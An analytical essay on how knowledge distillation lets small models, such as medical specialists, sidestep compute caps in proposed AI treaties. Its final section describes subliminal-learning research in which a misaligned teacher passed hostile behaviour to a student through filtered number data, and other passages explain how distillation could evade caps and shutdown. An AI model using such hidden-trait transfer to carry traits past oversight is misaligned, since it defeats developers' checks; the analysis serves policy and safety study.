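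Existing thresholds also account for some distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in the post-training of this year's frontier models. A cap based on what current models can do is therefore based on many models that learned from others, including Qwen3-4B, which falls just under 10^24 FLOP. The cap would allow more capable models than its drafters intended only if later students gained more from their teachers than these models did.

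### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses a measure called effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms and data:

Effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If distillation makes training ten times as efficient, a student model trained with 10^24 FLOP is as capable as a model trained without distillation with 10^25 FLOP. Published estimates of this efficiency gain vary widely.

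| Evidence | Compute saved | Effective compute at a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Best students in data from Pistillo and Villalobos | 2.5-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Working assumption of Pistillo and Villalobos | Up to 10-fold | Up to 10^25 |
| DistilBERT, cited by Epoch AI | 30- to 40-fold | 3 to 4 × 10^25 |

DistilBERT, a small student of Google's early language model BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. These figures may overstate the benefit of distillation, because an ordinary model of DistilBERT's size might have come fairly close to BERT without a teacher. The proper comparison is with the undistilled model that matches the student's performance using the least training compute, and few studies make it.

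The estimates differ so much because the gain from distillation depends on the test, as controlled experiments show. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, either with the answers alone or with worked solutions from commercial models. Using worked solutions instead of answers alone raised its score from 3% to between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only from 11% to between 12% and 16% on MATH, a harder set. Before this training, the model scored below 1% on GSM8K, so part of its gain there may have come from learning how to set out an answer.

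A student model that is already capable may gain nothing from distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from a Qwen3 model twice its size. Its score went from 68.4% to 67.8% on a mathematics test and from 94.5% to 91.5% on a programming test. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks distilled data probably helps most when a model enters a new field, and that much more training must follow. If so, medical specialists would be among the students that gain most, though mainly in medicine.

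The saving also shrinks if the total includes the teacher's compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds the compute for generating the teacher's text to the compute for training the student, and the teacher's part is usually larger. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared three teachers for one small student. Distillation needed less text than ordinary training, but with two of the three teachers it took more compute to reach the same result. Neither calculation includes the compute for training the teacher, which would eliminate the saving if the teacher were used for only one student.

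Over time, distillation combines with other improvements. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score on a set of common tests fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Distillation is one likely cause, but the estimate does not isolate its effect. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. It notes that some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models, so distillation cannot be the whole explanation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation mainly explains why good models keep getting cheaper to run, and does not quantify its effect on training.

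Even a critic of MIRI's method, commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 within a year. The compute needed would then have gone from well above MIRI's cap to well below it.

### When the teacher is already legal

Defenders of specialists can reply that students usually lag behind their teachers, and under MIRI's draft this reply is strong. The draft lets people keep using existing models above the cap because MIRI does not consider them dangerous in the relevant sense. MedPsy closed 63% of the gap to its teacher on closed-ended tests, and anyone who wanted the teacher's full ability could use the teacher. A student like this therefore adds little to what the drafters have already accepted.

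The reply is weaker if the teacher is a model that most people are not allowed to use. Suppose the treaty's administrators let a group of hospitals train a model with 10^26 FLOP, on condition that it stays in a supervised data centre. The hospitals then train small student models on its answers and send these to clinics around the world, which spreads some of the large model's ability outside the data centre. A teacher trained in secret raises the same problem.

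Miotti's treaty would have a similar problem. It would require people to delete today's large models, but not necessarily student models that fall below its thresholds. A company that expected the treaty could distil its best model beforehand and legally keep part of an ability the treaty was meant to remove.

Small students are also harder to control after training. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few. A distilled student can need far less hardware, and MedPsy runs on a phone. If a government later decided that a teacher had been too dangerous, it could shut down the data centres running that teacher, but students on other devices would still work.

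A student can also outperform its teacher, as RaDaR and the Goedel provers did on tasks with checkable answers. A developer might use such a student to teach the next one, and keep improving its models without any single training run exceeding the cap. The known examples are all in narrow fields, and Baichuan has reported only one round of its self-distillation. A more general method would be more likely to fall under the treaty's limits on research.

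### Good at medicine, or good only at medicine

A medical specialist may also be good at other things, such as programming, so another reply, that it is safe because it is narrow, is mistaken. A specialist built on a general backbone usually starts out with such skills. The original Qwen3-4B, a close relative of MedPsy's backbone, scored 73.8% on a competition mathematics test before any specialist medical training.

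The few available measurements suggest that training determines how much of this ability survives. Google's 2025 technical report on MedGemma says the model keeps the general capabilities of Gemma 3, but ether0 lost its base model's ability to hold a conversation. In *DistillGuard*, the student trained on full reasoning kept nearly all its mathematical ability, while one trained on answers alone fell from 68.4% to 31.4%. A developer who wants a good assistant for doctors will choose training that preserves reasoning, so the most useful specialists are also likely to stay the most general.

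There is a better version of the reply. The specialist need not be incapable outside medicine, as long as medical training has not made it more capable there:

Gain outside the field = specialist's score outside medicine − backbone's score outside medicine

For a cap meant to prevent superintelligence, a developer could test the base model on programming, AI research and long independent tasks before and after medical training, at little cost. If the scores barely change, the specialist is a model the cap already allowed, with medical skill added.

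Pistillo and Villalobos give some reason to expect a small gain, since fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. But they also cite a method that greatly improved performance on a range of tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original training compute, and MedPsy's post-training used about 0.1%. Practice at weighing evidence about a patient could plausibly improve a model's reasoning about other subjects. No one seems to have published measurements of whether a medical specialist becomes better at AI research.

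#### Removing one skill from a general model

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit the model's hacking ability. Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
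|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The new training added 47.7 points to K3's score and would have added 57.2 without the cuts, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The released model also scored 65.7% on a difficult test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Much of the remaining hacking skill probably came from skill at programming, because finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes much of the knowledge needed to exploit it.

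A hospital could go further than Moonshot, which wanted to sell a strong programming model, by choosing a backbone trained on little code and accepting the loss in performance. It could also train a narrow model from the start, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. But a specialist that reads patients' notes and research papers needs broad training in language and reasoning, which also supports many other skills.

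A narrow medical model still has the knowledge of germs and poisons that leads some companies to guard their models, because that knowledge is part of medicine and can be used for good or harm. Researchers have also found that further training can weaken a general model's safeguards, even when the developer does not intend it. Narrowness therefore addresses the fear that AI will escape human control better than the fear that people will misuse biology.

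### Changing the rules as students improve

A cap's administrators can change it over time. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change would last thirty days unless the United States and China approved it for longer. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors would check that developers used only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, could ask for copies of the model during training, and could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors could therefore approve distillation for a cancer specialist and refuse it for a general programming model.

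MedPsy's post-training took only about a tenth of the compute at which inspection begins, so these inspectors would never review most specialists like it. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about 18 hours, by MIRI's estimate of how fast the chips run in practice. Lowering the threshold tenfold would subject such projects to inspection, along with a great many harmless ones. MIRI set the threshold at 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

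Barnett accepts that thresholds must fall as training becomes more efficient, but they can only fall so far. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working. Restrictions on research are meant to delay that point, but they would have to cover general improvements in distillation, which could also help hospitals.

Counting the teacher's compute would also close part of the gap, but it would exclude many useful students. A more targeted rule would apply only to teachers exempted from the cap. Administrators could approve a large medical model on condition that they supervise the training of its students, however little compute each one takes. Students of older, openly available models add least to the danger, and this rule would not affect them.

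A rule about training would still not account for what a student can do with more compute per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. The gains mostly level off after that, except in mathematics and programming. QED-Nano matched its teacher by using more compute on each answer. A distilled student can therefore be more capable than its training compute suggests, both because it learned from a teacher and because it can work longer on each question.

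### Inherited errors and biases

A student can also inherit its teacher's biases. Busbridge and colleagues warn that this will happen even if the student trains on unbiased text, although they did not measure it. Their warning is plausible because the student learns from the teacher's answers or probabilities, and the text supplies only the questions.

Suppose a teacher model tends to treat chest pain as less urgent when the patient is a woman. On multiple-choice exam questions, rejection sampling would remove the traces in which this bias led to a wrong answer. But it would not remove advice that is slightly too relaxed about when to call an ambulance, because there is no answer key for that. The student model could learn the bias from thousands of replies that each look reasonable. To detect it, a developer would need to compare the advice given for patients who differ only in sex, and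 do the same for age, ethnicity and other characteristics.

Such errors are harder to notice when specialists share a teacher. If two hospitals use different specialists that learned from the same model, the specialists may give the same wrong answer, and a doctor may take their agreement as confirmation. A frozen teacher would make this worse, since new students could keep learning the same mistakes for years. Developers can reduce the risk by adding a second teacher from another company, though Tether found that mixing two teachers' answers could weaken a student's health advice.

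### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Students can pick up traits even from data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the data never mentioned owls.

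The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made malicious, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems, which are much closer to what developers use to train specialists.

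It generally appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same weights. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect on a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have moved by a small amount d. On any text, its output differs from the student's by about J × d, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

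s = k × Jᵀ × J × d

where k is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is then

d · s = k × |J × d|²

Whatever the text is about, the training step either moves the student in the direction the teacher changed or doesn't move it along that direction at all. The student may therefore pick up other traits that came with the teacher's change. This is guaranteed only if the two models started from the same weights.

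Later work suggests the effect is real but easily disrupted. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

MedPsy is probably at low risk of this kind of transfer. Its teacher and backbone almost certainly both come from the Qwen3 family, but models of such different sizes cannot have started from the same weights. The risk is higher with self-distillation. Baichuan-M3 learned from specially trained copies of a single starting model, so a fault that one copy acquired could pass to the merged model through text that looked harmless. Developers who lose access to large teachers are likely to rely more on self-distillation. They would need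 to test how the finished student behaves, because inspecting its training data might not reveal such a fault.
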